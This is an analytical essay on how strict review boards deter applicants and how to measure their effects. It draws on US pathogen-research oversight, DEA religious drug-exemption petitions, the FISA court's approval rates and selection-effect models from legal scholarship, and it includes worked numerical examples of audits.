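Two American reviews have left enough of a record to look for both causes. One covered experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and the other covers the religious use of illegal drugs.

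### Four reviews of pandemic research

In 2011 an American and a Dutch research group altered bird flu viruses to make them more transmissible. Critics feared that an accident with such a virus could start a pandemic. The US government stopped funding experiments of this kind in October 2014. In 2017 HHS replaced the pause with a review under the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework.

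The framework applied to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are pathogens likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death, and which somebody has made more transmissible or more virulent. Viruses found in nature didn't count, and neither did changes made for surveillance or vaccine production. To qualify for HHS money, a project had to meet eight criteria:

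- Independent experts consider the science sound.
- The pathogen is a credible source of a future pandemic.
- The potential benefits justify the risks.
- No safer method would answer the question equally well.
- The laboratory can work safely and respond to an accident.
- The researchers will communicate the results responsibly.
- The type of funding allows the government to manage the risks.
- The work is ethically justifiable.

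Researchers couldn't apply to the review group directly. They applied to a funder such as NIH, which referred a proposal to the group if it "reasonably anticipated" that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the framework gave funders no standard for interpreting that phrase. The group also kept its membership and the details of its deliberations secret, according to a 2023 New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald.

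The group reviewed four projects. The outcomes come from *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a page by ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness.

| Referred | Proposed work | Finding on the enhanced-pathogen work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | How H7N9 bird flu could spread through the air | Acceptable with changes | Funds released in 2019 |
| 2018 | How bird flu viruses spread among mammals | Acceptable with changes | Funds released in 2019 |
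| 2019 | Part of a network of influenza research centres | Not acceptable as proposed | Only the rest of the project funded |
| 2024 | Not public, but mostly work on enhanced pathogens | Not acceptable as proposed | Nothing funded |

With two approvals out of four, the standard hardly seems impossible to meet, but the successful applicants had a long wait. Both projects already had funding when the pause of October 2014 stopped their enhanced-pathogen work, and the money for that work didn't return until 2019. The pause lasted until 2017 and accounts for most of the delay.

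Troy Sutton, a virologist at Pennsylvania State University, proposed the third project the group reviewed, according to the NZ Herald. While studying H7N9 in ferrets, he had noticed mutations in viruses that spread from one animal to another. He wanted to build viruses with those mutations and see whether they spread better. By his account, he proposed this in 2018, and in February 2020 the group was satisfied that he could proceed once he clarified a few points, which he did that summer. NIH then told him by phone that it wouldn't fund the ferret studies and mentioned the controversy in the news about such work. An NIH official said the proposal had needed more review and had arrived near the busy end of the financial year.

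If this is the project in the table's third row, the two accounts are hard to reconcile. ASPR attributes the negative finding to the review group, while Sutton says the group was ready to let him go ahead. The words "as proposed" might cover a request for clarifications. Other virologists would conclude from ASPR's account that the project fell short of the threshold, but from Sutton's that a project can meet the threshold and still fail because the funder fears a scandal. Outsiders can't tell which account is right because the deliberations are secret.

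### Why the group saw only four

The New York Times article attributes the small number partly to scientists who shelved proposals because they feared a long review. Nearly two dozen virologists told its reporters of a general retreat from sensitive experiments. Anice Lowen, an influenza researcher at Emory University, said that colleagues were backing away "just in anticipation of the delays and paperwork". Sutton had welcomed oversight and even sought a second government review that he could have avoided, but he gave up proposing such work because the process was too costly and unpredictable for his laboratory.

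These accounts blame how the review was conducted more than the standard it applied. But they come from interviews, some of them anonymous, and the article doesn't count the shelved proposals or include an independent assessment of their merit. Politics also had an effect that is hard to separate from the board's. In 2023 the US Agency for International Development cancelled a \$125 million programme to collect animal viruses after two senators demanded an end to it. The scientists had not proposed any gain-of-function work, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new abilities. A virologist who saw this might well avoid the whole field, even if the review group were quick and open.

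Missed referrals could also explain the low number. One scientist had asked to add a mutation from highly contagious coronavirus variants to a weakened form of the virus. Health officials held the proposal for more than a year because it might count as gain-of-function research. He knew little about who was assessing it or which precautions would satisfy them. In the board's records, a proposal held up at that stage looks the same as one that nobody wrote. Officials can also clear a project that the board should have reviewed. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, describes one disputed clearance, based on emails the group obtained through a lawsuit.

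There may have been few projects to review. In Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), a scientist named Imperiale estimates that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do the most worrying kind of work, a handful of them in the United States. If five American laboratories each had one suitable idea every two years, they would produce about 17 proposals over seven years, and 13 would be missing. If each had an idea only every six years, they would produce about six, and two would be missing. Nobody has published how often these laboratories have such ideas, which would settle the question.

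### From a review to a prohibition

In May 2024 the White House announced that it would replace the P3CO framework with a policy covering many more experiments (University of Nebraska Medical Center, *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*, 2024). Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that she was cautiously optimistic the new policy wouldn't discourage needed research. Another expert complained that the public would still learn too little about the projects under review.

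The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2024), but Reason (2025) reports that the new Trump administration suspended it in January. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend research that might be "dangerous gain-of-function" until a new policy was ready. The order allowed 120 days for that policy, but it took more than 14 months. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, puts the number of suspended projects at 40. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

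The new policy, which the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it evade immunity or recreating an extinct one. Research that seeks such an outcome, or carries a substantial risk of it, is ineligible if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The rule covers all biological agents, not only those that could cause a pandemic.

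A single review body for all funding agencies will examine borderline projects, but only to check that they are not prohibited. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. Still, the two bird flu projects approved with changes would probably fail today. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, who supports the policy, interprets it as a ban on experiments like those of 2011.

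The policy also addresses several complaints about the P3CO group. The new body has to name its members, report on its recommendations every year and aim to finish each review within 90 days. Because the government is improving the procedure and raising the threshold at the same time, a later change in the number of proposals won't show whether the old procedure or the old threshold had been deterring researchers.

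It is hard to tell in advance where the borderline falls. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that agencies could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall, who was hopeful in 2024, thinks the 2026 version is meant to discourage all kinds of infectious-disease research. The American Society for Microbiology also objects to the broad definitions (ASM, 2026).

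Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that officials have already flagged stay suspended until both a review body and guidance for institutions are in place. The policy sets deadlines of 18 October 2026 for the body and 17 November for the guidance, although another passage gives agencies until January 2027 for the guidance.

### Petitions to use illegal drugs in worship

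The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 bars the federal government from substantially burdening someone's religious practice unless it has a compelling reason and uses the least restrictive means. In 2006 the Supreme Court applied this to a sect that drinks ayahuasca, a tea containing the illegal hallucinogen DMT. The government couldn't rely on the drug's general dangers and had to justify denying an exemption to that particular group. In response, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) created a procedure in 2009 for requesting such exemptions.

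According to GAO's *Drug Control* (2024), petitioners must show that drug law substantially burdens a sincere religious practice. The DEA asks for details of the religion's history, beliefs, structure and rituals, as well as the drug, the amounts and the places of use. Petitioners sign under penalty of perjury. DEA staff may then visit, interview members and investigate the group's past conduct. A group that wins its petition must still apply for and receive a DEA registration before it may use the drug.

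Twenty-four petitioners asked the DEA for an exemption from October 2015 to January 2024. The DEA granted none and refused two. Eight withdrew, and 14 were still waiting, one of them after almost eight years.

The DEA's approval rate was therefore 0%, but it had decided only two petitions. A board that approved half of its petitions would refuse two in a row a quarter of the time. The record is much stronger evidence of delay than of a high threshold. The eight withdrawals are also ambiguous, because the DEA treats a petition as withdrawn if the petitioner doesn't answer a request for information within 60 days.

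GAO interviewed nine lawyers and advocates about what deterred their clients. Five complained of confusing guidance and poor communication, five of the lack of a clear timetable, and five thought the DEA was unlikely to grant an exemption for psilocybin, the hallucinogen in some mushrooms. Three said the DEA asked for too much. Some of them based their expectation of refusal on the record of zero approvals, which was largely a product of delay. A slow board can evidently acquire a reputation for strictness without refusing many people. (GAO didn't choose the nine as a representative sample, and all of them had reason to be critical.)

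A congregation has to give up its sacrament while it waits for a decision. Mondaq's *DEA Gives Church Green Light On Ayahuasca* points out that this can weaken the petition, because a group that manages without the drug for years may find it harder to prove that its faith requires it. A group that keeps using the drug may have to describe a crime in its own petition. Psilocybin was the main drug in fewer than 1% of the investigations that the DEA closed between 2018 and 2023, so for many groups, petitioning would mean giving up the sacrament to avoid a prosecution that is already unlikely.

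The best-documented refusal is that of Soul Quest, an ayahuasca church in Florida. It petitioned in 2017 and heard nothing until it sued in 2020, when the DEA acknowledged the petition in an undated letter. The DEA refused the petition in 2021. It judged that Soul Quest was promoting ayahuasca for therapy and self-help, not as a sincere exercise of religion. It also concluded that accommodating the practice would endanger public health or let the drug reach other users. According to Harris Sliwoski, a law firm critical of the decision, the DEA's reasons included that members had mentioned the church's central text only once in interviews and that participants didn't have to profess belief in it.

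The first approval without a lawsuit came in 2025. The DEA allowed the Church of Gaia, in Washington State, to use ayahuasca, according to Marijuana Moment's *DEA Approves Church's Petition To Use Psychedelics In Religious Ceremonies*. It isn't clear why this petition succeeded, and the terms may be confidential, so other churches can learn little from it except that approval is possible.

Litigation remains the more familiar route. In October 2026, an Iowa church reached an agreement with the DEA after years in court (Reisman, 2026, *After Litigation, Ayahuasca Church Gets DEA Registration*). It is apparently the Iowaska Church of Healing, which first petitioned in 2019. A Maine church sued in 2026, according to The Microdose's *Researchers ask probing questions about methylone study*. A Phoenix church has won \$2 million in legal fees, and the government is contesting its request for another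 \$240,000. The government argues that the lawsuit was unnecessary because the church could have used an administrative process (Capriel, 2026, *US Fights Ayahuasca Church's \$240K Fee Bid As Excessive*). The church had good reason to doubt that, given what happened to the 24 petitioners.

### Six responses to a strict board

The two records suggest that deterred applicants may respond in six ways, with very different effects on risk. Critics and defenders both tend to talk as if these applicants always abandon their projects.

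| Response | Evidence | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the project | Virologists report shelving proposals | Removes the risk, along with any benefit |
| Redesign it | Sutton switched to a weakened virus | Lowers the risk if the new design is safer |
| Describe it so that no review follows | No confirmed case in either record | Leaves the risk unreviewed |
| Move to another funder or country | Scientists say it happens, but name no project | Could raise or lower the risk |
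| Sue | Soul Quest and several other churches | Depends on the ruling |
| Proceed without permission | Lawyers told GAO that some clients do | Leaves the risk unreviewed |

What applicants do instead depends heavily on what the board controls. A virologist who needs a federal grant can't carry on without one, so they can realistically only drop the experiment, change it or find other money. A congregation can keep using a drug in private, and may see no way to change the practice if the drug is its sacrament. A company can also avoid the board, but without breaking any rule, by keeping an AI model for internal use when only public release requires a review.

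Redesign is often what a board should want, but it can defeat a project's purpose. In 2021 NIH gave Sutton money to put the mutations into a weakened virus and study it in a dish instead of in ferrets. He considered this safer but less informative. Other scientists doubted that they would have learned enough from the ferret studies to justify the risk. If they were right, little was lost. Similarly, researchers who faced the fetal tissue board could redesign their projects only by giving up the tissue.

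Moving a project can defeat the purpose of the review. Suppose 100 projects each carry one unit of risk. If a strict review leads researchers to drop 50, redesign 20 at half the risk, and move 30 to laboratories where the risk is twice as high, the total falls from 100 to 70. If they drop only 20, redesign 20, and move 60, it rises to 130. The scientists quoted by the NZ Herald claim that American reviews are driving work to countries with weaker safety practices. The claim is plausible, but we can't conclude that total risk has risen without a count of the projects that moved.

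The new pathogen policy is meant to close some of these routes around review. Institutions with federal life-science funding must look for dangerous gain-of-function work funded by others and report it each year. The policy can't prohibit such work, because that would take a new law. It also exempts purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern is involved.

Describing a project so that it escapes review has also become riskier. Lead researchers must state in writing whether their work could be dangerous gain-of-function research, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative statements. A researcher who makes a false statement, or fails to recognise and report a danger that emerges later, can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

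Penalties like these don't necessarily bring more projects to the board. Suppose a researcher would gain 30 by leaving out an awkward detail and lose 5 by going through a slow review. An expected penalty of 40 turns the gain from leaving out the detail into a loss of 10. Both options are now worse than dropping the project, so the researcher drops it. If a faster review had made going to the board worth 15, the same penalty would have sent the project there. Researchers who are honestly unsure whether their project needs review face much the same choice.

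Suing mostly suits applicants who can find lawyers and wait. It becomes more attractive when the government has to pay a successful church's legal costs, and can then become the normal way to apply. Lawsuits are a poor substitute for a working board because they favour groups with good legal advice, however safe or unsafe their practices are. Carrying on without permission is cheaper but still risky. Curley (2026), in *Psilocybin Church Leader Asks 10th Circ. To Redo Ruling*, reports on a court decision that lets officials prosecute a Utah church and its founder for drug use.

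### Changing the procedure without lowering the threshold

Deadlines address delay, the cause that applicants in both systems complain about most clearly. In the research project example, a decision within one year would raise the owner's expected gain from 17 to 35, enough to justify applying. There is little evidence from real boards. After Soul Quest sued, the DEA agreed to respond within 14 days of receiving the information it had requested, and to decide within 75 days of completing its fact-finding. It did decide, after years of silence, but this was one case under pressure from a lawsuit, and a board can postpone such a deadline by continuing to ask questions.

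A deadline also needs a rule for what happens when the board misses it. If silence counts as approval, a busy board will let through requests it would have refused, but if it counts as refusal, the board can refuse people by ignoring them. A safer rule would let the applicant go to court or to a senior official once the time is up. Even a refusal has some value to a DEA petitioner if it comes promptly, because the petitioner then has 30 days to take the decision to an appeals court.

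GAO recommended in 2024 that the DEA set time limits, explain what information petitioners should provide and how it judges sincerity, and tell them how to check on their petitions' progress. The DEA agreed. It had begun drafting a rule on petitions in 2019. It sent a draft for legal review in January 2026, and the draft came back with comments in February. GAO still lists all four recommendations as open.

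Publishing the criteria should take the DEA little work, because its investigators already have internal guidance on the factors that courts consider. Groups could then judge their chances before giving up their sacrament. The experiment in Indonesia, where officials explained the programme and gave sample questions beforehand, is at least consistent with the idea that informed applicants judge well whether to apply. But scientists still shelved proposals after the P3CO framework published its eight criteria. The criteria covered how the review group would judge a project, but not whether a funder would refer it or how long the process would take. A board therefore has to publish the rule for referral as well.

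Precise rules make it easier to design a project that stays just outside them. Wain-Hobson welcomes case-by-case review of borderline pathogen research because no list can anticipate everything that scientists will try. One compromise is to keep a broad rule and publish short, anonymous summaries of past decisions. The project refused under P3CO in 2024 remains secret, so anyone planning similar work can't learn from the decision.

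Early consultation helps most when an applicant could fix a problem but doesn't know about it. The virologist with the coronavirus proposal said there were ways to do the work safely, but nobody told him which would be acceptable. The strongest evidence for consultation comes from endangered species reviews, where the fisheries service proposed an alternative in all 72 cases in which it found jeopardy. But the law required the service to look for one, so a board that merely offers to talk may achieve less. Consultation is also harder for the DEA, because groups that already use a drug won't speak freely to an agency that could prosecute them. The DEA could promise not to use what they say in a consultation as evidence against them, or let a group's lawyers ask questions without naming the group.

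Conditional approval has the most direct support. The P3CO group required changes to both projects it cleared, meant to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, and the funder wrote these into the terms of the awards. In the merger study by Seldeslachts and colleagues, blocking mergers reduced later filings but approving them with conditions didn't, although the study didn't show whether the additional filings were harmless. Conditions leave the approval threshold unchanged only if they bring the request up to it. Part of the DEA's case against Soul Quest was that some of its plant material had passed through an intermediary on its way from the Netherlands. Harris Sliwoski argues that the DEA could have required direct shipment. That wouldn't have resolved the DEA's doubts about sincerity, but if a church's only fault were poor control of the drug, the DEA could enforce such a condition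 through the inspections that registration already involves.

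## How to tell whether a strict board works

Suppose a board sets deadlines and publishes its criteria, and its approval rate then falls from 40% to 30%. The board may have become harsher. It may also have attracted people who used to stay away, some with weaker requests. Judging the reform requires knowing how the mix of requests changed. Legal scholars have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, which arises because only some disputes reach a judge.

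### Why decided cases are unusual

Priest and Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that the disputes that go to trial are not a random or representative sample of all disputes. People can settle instead, and whether they do depends on what they expect the court to decide.

Their model places each dispute on a line, according to how far the defendant's behaviour departed from the legal standard. The standard is a point on that line, and the plaintiff wins every case beyond it. In a negligence case, for example, the less care the defendant took, the further along the line the case lies. Both sides know the standard, but each estimates the position of the case with some error. Let $P_p$ be the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins, and $P_d$ the defendant's estimate of the same chance. If $J$ is the damages, $C$ the two sides' combined cost of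 a trial and $S$ their combined cost of settling, they go to trial when

$$P_p - P_d > \frac{C - S}{J}$$

If a trial costs 30 more than a settlement and the damages are 100, the case will go to trial only if the plaintiff rates their own chance of winning more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant rates it.

A gap that large is likely only in close cases. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, by Klerman and Lee, gives an example. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly at the standard and so sees a 50% chance of winning. A defendant whose estimate is one standard deviation lower gives the plaintiff a 16% chance. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If both estimates are two standard deviations lower, the two sides disagree about the facts by the same amount, but they put the plaintiff's chances at about 2% and 0.1%, so they settle.

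Trials therefore consist largely of close cases, which plaintiffs win about as often as they lose. In the model, the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50% as both sides' estimates become more accurate, if they have equal amounts at stake. This holds wherever the legal standard is set. Priest and Klein concluded that nobody could infer from win rates whether the law favoured plaintiffs or defendants.

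Unlike a party to a lawsuit, a company that decides not to apply to a review board has nobody to settle with and goes without approval. Clarke analyzes a body that hears only one side in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?* If requests take money or effort and applicants know what the body will accept, they submit only requests that are very likely to succeed, so the approval rate should be close to 100%, not 50%.

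Suppose 100 candidates have merit scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the board approves those above 60. If candidates know their scores, 40 apply and all 40 succeed. If the board raises the threshold to 80, 20 apply and all 20 succeed. The approval rate is 100% both times, although the board approves half as many candidates at the higher threshold.

The main criticism of Priest and Klein is that their strongest conclusion holds only when the parties predict almost perfectly. They put the American settlement rate at about 99% because only about 1% of cases went to trial. But judges dispose of many cases without a trial, and Klerman and Lee put the rate nearer two thirds in the United States and often at 20% or lower in other countries. When predictions are less accurate, selection is only partial, and win rates contain some information about the law.

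The same is true of the board in the example. If every applicant overrates their score by 5 points, 45 apply at the lower threshold and 40 succeed, a rate of 89%. At the higher threshold, 25 apply and 20 succeed, a rate of 80%. The approval rate now changes with the threshold, but an outsider could infer the threshold from the rate only if they knew how merit is distributed and how badly applicants misjudge it.

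### A court that approves nearly everything

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court appears to be the opposite of a strict board. It decides whether federal agencies may carry out surveillance and searches for foreign intelligence, usually after hearing only the government. It denied 11 of the 33,900 requests it received from 1979 to 2012, an approval rate of 99.97%, and critics called it a rubber stamp.

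Its defenders answer that the government changes or withdraws weak applications before the court formally decides them. The government normally submits a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A court staff lawyer analyses it, a judge forms a preliminary view, and the staff tell the government what that view is. The government can then add information, narrow the request, ask for a hearing or drop the application. In a letter to Congress, Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, reported that 24.4% of matters submitted from July to September 2013 underwent substantive changes because of the court's questions or actions. He cautioned that it could be a judgement call whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it.

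More recent figures show that the approval rate depends heavily on whether one counts proposed or final applications. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reports that in 2025 the court approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance, changing the proposed orders in eight. The same report gives the court administration's count of proposed applications, which also covers physical searches. Of these 257 applications, the court granted 157 (61%) as proposed, changed 82, refused 15 in part and refused three completely.

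The lower figure counts an application as denied if the government dropped it after learning that the court wouldn't grant it. It still leaves out some of the court's influence. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, the count of changes covers only the orders that the government drafts for the judge to sign, so it excludes any facts the government adds to the application itself because of a judge's questions.

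Even these better figures are hard to interpret. The court changed or partly refused 26% of the surveillance and search applications it decided in 2024, and changed or refused 39% in 2025. The court may have become stricter, but the government may also have submitted weaker applications or asked for more unusual kinds of surveillance.

Clarke points out that federal and state agencies made 50,419 requests for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 1968 and 2012, and judges approved 99.93%. He thinks this supports the selection argument, but accepts that a critic could call those judges rubber stamps too. His argument shows that the approval rate is poor evidence against the court, but not that the court does its job well. The number of changes to applications makes it hard to believe that nobody reads them. To find out whether the court approves surveillance it should refuse, someone independent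 would have to read the files, most of which are secret.

Informal warnings can also make a strict board look lenient. Suppose 30 applicants send in drafts, 20 drop out after the staff tell them not to apply, and the board approves 5 of the remaining 10. Its official approval rate is 50%, but only 17% of those who sent in drafts were approved.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Better counts of requests still wouldn't show which refusals were mistakes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this difficulty using the example of bail. Researchers can see whether a released defendant returns to court, but not whether a jailed defendant would have returned, so the judge's decisions determine which outcomes, or labels, appear in the data.

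Suppose a board has approved 40 requests, of which 2 led to harm, and refused 60. The harm rate among approvals is 5%, but the rate among the refused requests, had they been approved, could be anything from zero to 100%. The board's outcome data would be the same whether all 60 refusals were mistaken or all 60 prevented harm.

The gap also makes it harder to improve a board's judgement. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that people who build prediction models from past human decisions often overlook this gap. A model trained on a strict board's approvals would learn from the few candidates the board considered safe, but its users would probably want to apply it to the candidates the board rejected. Human reviewers who learn from experience have the same difficulty.

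Researchers can use several methods to recover information about the missing candidates. Each method covers only some of them, so the choice depends on whether researchers suspect a problem with the board's decisions, its threshold or its effect on applicants.

### Following refused candidates elsewhere

Refused candidates sometimes go ahead elsewhere. When one medical journal refuses a manuscript, another may publish it, and researchers can then count its citations. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet* in 2003 and 2004. The three journals accepted only 62, or about 6%, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014). In total, 808 were eventually published, including those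 that appeared elsewhere.

On the whole, the editors and reviewers judged well. Among refused manuscripts, those that editors turned down without peer review later received fewer citations than those they sent to reviewers. Manuscripts with lower scores from reviewers also received fewer. But the journals had refused the 14 most cited articles, 12 of them without peer review.

The journals accepted 62 of the 808 manuscripts that were eventually published, or about 8%. If they had picked 62 at random, they would have accepted about one of the top 14 on average, and would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. Missing all 14 is therefore good evidence that the journals couldn't reliably recognise the most influential work, but weak evidence that they were biased against it.

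Two other studies give more support to editors' judgment. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* followed papers that a social simulation journal had rejected. Those later published in other journals averaged about 14 citations, compared with 34 for the papers the journal had published. In ecology, *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* found that rejected manuscripts later published in a journal of similar standing received 16% fewer citations than the typical paper there.

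Citations are an imperfect measure of merit, and a paper probably gets some just because a famous journal published it. Authors may also improve a manuscript after a refusal, so the version that succeeds may not be the one the first journal saw. Of the manuscripts that Siler and colleagues followed, 200 were never published.

This method works for a safety board only if refused candidates can go ahead elsewhere and someone records the results. For example, a drug refused in one country may be on sale in another. But the most dangerous candidates are the least likely to go ahead elsewhere, so the ones researchers can follow will tend to look safer than the refused candidates as a whole. This makes the board seem harsher than it was.

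### Comparing lenient and strict reviewers

Some reviewers approve more requests than others. If a board assigns requests to reviewers at random, the outcomes of the lenient reviewers' additional approvals show what would have happened if the strict reviewers had approved some of the requests they refused.

Suppose two reviewers each decide 200 requests. The lenient one approves 100, of which 10 turn out to be harmful. The strict one approves 60, of which 4 turn out to be harmful. The lenient reviewer therefore approved 6 more harmful requests and 34 more harmless ones. So for each additional harmful request the strict reviewer rejected, almost six additional harmless ones were rejected too.

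Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences between judges to test algorithms, a method they call contraction. They start with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, because that judge's record contains the most outcomes. The algorithm then removes the defendants it rates riskiest until the share still released matches that of a stricter judge. The researchers count how many of the remaining defendants broke their bail conditions, which lets them compare the algorithm with the stricter judge at the same level of strictness.

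The comparison assumes that the lenient reviewer would have approved nearly everything the strict one approved. If the two care about different risks, the 40 additional approvals aren't a separate group of requests. The comparison also can't show what would have happened with the 100 requests that even the lenient reviewer refused, so it can't test a policy more lenient than anyone's actual practice. Many strict boards decide too few cases for this method, or decide them all as one committee, which leaves no individual reviewers to compare. A committee's recorded votes can show which requests were close, but not how the refused ones would have turned out.

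### Watching a change of threshold

An unexpected rule change can reveal how cases that normally go undecided would turn out. In the thirteenth century, people could bring private criminal prosecutions and then settle them. Judges later stopped accepting the settlements and took jury verdicts anyway, which seems to have surprised the parties for a time. Klerman and Lee report Klerman's comparison of verdicts from that period, in which juries found the defendant guilty in 82% of the unsettled cases but only 37% of the settled ones. The settled cases had been very different from those that courts normally decided.

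A board can use a change of threshold in a similar way if it applies the new threshold to requests that have already arrived. Suppose it has 100 pending requests, would have approved 10 under the old threshold, and approves 30 under the new one. Applicants submitted these requests before they knew about the change, so the 20 additional approvals come from the mix of requests the board received under the old threshold. The board can follow these 20 to learn how many the old threshold would have wrongly refused.

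If requests rise from 100 a year to 160 after a board lowers its threshold, the old threshold was probably deterring some of the additional 60. The board still needs to assess the new requests, because the easier test will attract some unsound ones. It also needs to keep its deadlines and paperwork the same, since changing them could affect the number of requests too. The US government, by contrast, changed the procedure for pathogen research along with the threshold.

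If a false approval could be disastrous, a board may not want to loosen its threshold just to learn from the result. It can instead ask reviewers to note, alongside each real decision, what they would have decided under a looser threshold. This takes little effort and identifies the requests that a change would affect. But it doesn't show how those requests would have turned out if approved, or how applicants would respond to a looser threshold.

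### Planted and duplicate files

Nikolic argues in *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* that scientific journals should record the basis of their editorial decisions and measure how reliable those decisions are. A review board can measure reliability by giving the same file to two panels that don't confer, then comparing their decisions.

The share of files on which two panels agree makes a strict board look more consistent than it is. If each panel approved 10% of files by lottery, they would still agree on 82% of them, mostly because both would refuse. A better measure is how often one panel approves a file that the other has approved, which would be 10% under the lottery. If the actual rate is 30%, most successful applicants were approved partly because of the panel they happened to get. Measuring this requires many files reviewed by both panels, since at a 10% approval rate each panel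 would approve only about five files out of 50.

Two panels can make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't show that they are accurate. To measure accuracy, auditors can plant requests that they already know should be approved or refused. They might take a sound request, remove a necessary safeguard from a copy, and give the original to one panel and the altered copy to another. If both panels refuse, the first has wrongly refused a sound request, and if both approve, the second has missed the flaw.

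Planted files test only for flaws that auditors think of, and reviewers who recognise a planted file may treat it differently. The board should tell reviewers in advance that it uses planted files, without saying which ones. These tests don't measure who applies, so the shunned board in the earlier comparison of three boards could pass them all.

### Finding the requests and referrals that never came

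To find deterred candidates, a board can survey a random sample of people eligible to apply. It can ask what projects they dropped in the past year, how far they had got and why they stopped. People who resent the board may exaggerate, and others may blame it for the loss of projects that would have run out of money anyway. Dated drafts and budgets would help separate real projects from passing ideas. Experts would then have to rate these projects, as they would the virologists' shelved proposals.

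When officials or managers decide which cases go to the board, the cases they hold back may still have files. Studdert and Mello had experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, including those that never went to trial. According to Klerman and Lee, 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. The claims that didn't reach trial were therefore more likely to involve an error than the ones that did.

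A referral audit applies the same idea to cases that nobody sent to the board. Suppose officials looked at 1,000 projects and referred none. Auditors read 100 of them at random and find 2 that should have gone to the board. The best estimate is 20 missed referrals, but because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be from about 2 to 70. Auditors could narrow the range by reading more of the projects that came close to meeting the referral rule. Such an audit of the funders' files might explain why the P3CO group saw only four projects. It can't find projects that researchers shelved before telling anyone, so a survey is still needed.

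### A worked example

Suppose a small national board reviews research with dangerous materials. (The numbers are invented.) Over three years it has approved 6 of 60 requests and refused the other 54. All 6 approved projects appear to be sound.

Auditors give independent experts 27 of the 54 refused requests, chosen at random. The experts judge 4 of these requests sound and 23 unsound. Doubling these figures gives an estimate of 8 wrong refusals and 46 correct ones. With the 6 approvals also counted as correct, the board seems to have been right in 52 of its 60 decisions, or 87%.

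The experts also mark the files against a looser threshold that the government is considering. All 4 of the sound projects would pass, and so would 2 of the unsound ones. For the full set of refusals, the change would therefore save 8 sound projects at the price of 4 false approvals. As before, let a false approval be $L$ times as bad as the loss of a sound candidate. The looser threshold is better if

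$$8 > 4L$$

or $L < 2$. A minister who puts $L$ at 4 would keep the strict threshold.

The auditors then survey 100 of the 300 laboratories that could have applied. The surveyed laboratories had dropped 30 projects over the same period, 20 of them because of the board's threshold. The experts judge 12 of the 20 to be sound and 8 unsound. Multiplying by three to cover all 300 laboratories gives 36 sound and 24 unsound projects that the board deterred.

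Suppose all 60 would apply under the looser threshold and pass at the same rates as the others. That adds 36 sound approvals and about 2 false ones. The change now saves 44 sound projects but adds 6 false approvals, so it is better if $L$ is below about 7.3, and the same minister should now favour it.

| | From the files alone | With deterred candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Sound candidates | 14 | 50 |
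| Sound candidates approved | 6 | 6 |
| False refusals | 8 | 8 |
| Sound candidates deterred | not counted | 36 |
| Unsound candidates kept out | 46 | 70 |
| Share of sound candidates approved | 43% | 12% |
| Looser threshold is better if $L$ is below | 2 | 7.3 |

Given the survey's sampling error alone, the number of deterred sound projects could be between about 20 and 55. If it is 20, the limit on $L$ falls to 4.7, which still favours the change. If instead only half of the deterred laboratories would actually apply, the limit falls to 5.2, which also favours the change. If both are true, the limit falls to 3.6 and the minister should keep the strict threshold.

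The experts can also make mistakes. If they judge one in ten unsound projects to be sound, about five of the eight apparent false refusals could be their error rather than the board's. An audit can easily overstate the number of false refusals when most refused projects really are unsound. Planted files would also show how often the experts are wrong.

Including the people who stayed away can also make the case for strictness stronger than it looks from the files alone. If the experts had found only 1 of the 20 dropped projects to be sound, the estimate would be that the board deterred 3 sound and 57 unsound projects. The looser threshold would then save 11 sound projects but add about 9 false approvals, so it would be better only if $L$ were below 1.2.

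### What a board should publish

By law, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts has to publish a yearly count of the applications that the surveillance court received, granted, modified and denied, as its *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* explains. If a court that handles secret intelligence can manage this, most review boards can too. A board with very few cases could combine several years to protect applicants' identities. An outsider who wants to evaluate a strict board would need:

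- the number of requests received, approved as submitted, approved with changes, refused and withdrawn, including drafts that applicants dropped after a warning
- the typical and longest waiting times, including requests that are still pending
- the number of cases that officials considered but didn't refer, and the results of referral audits
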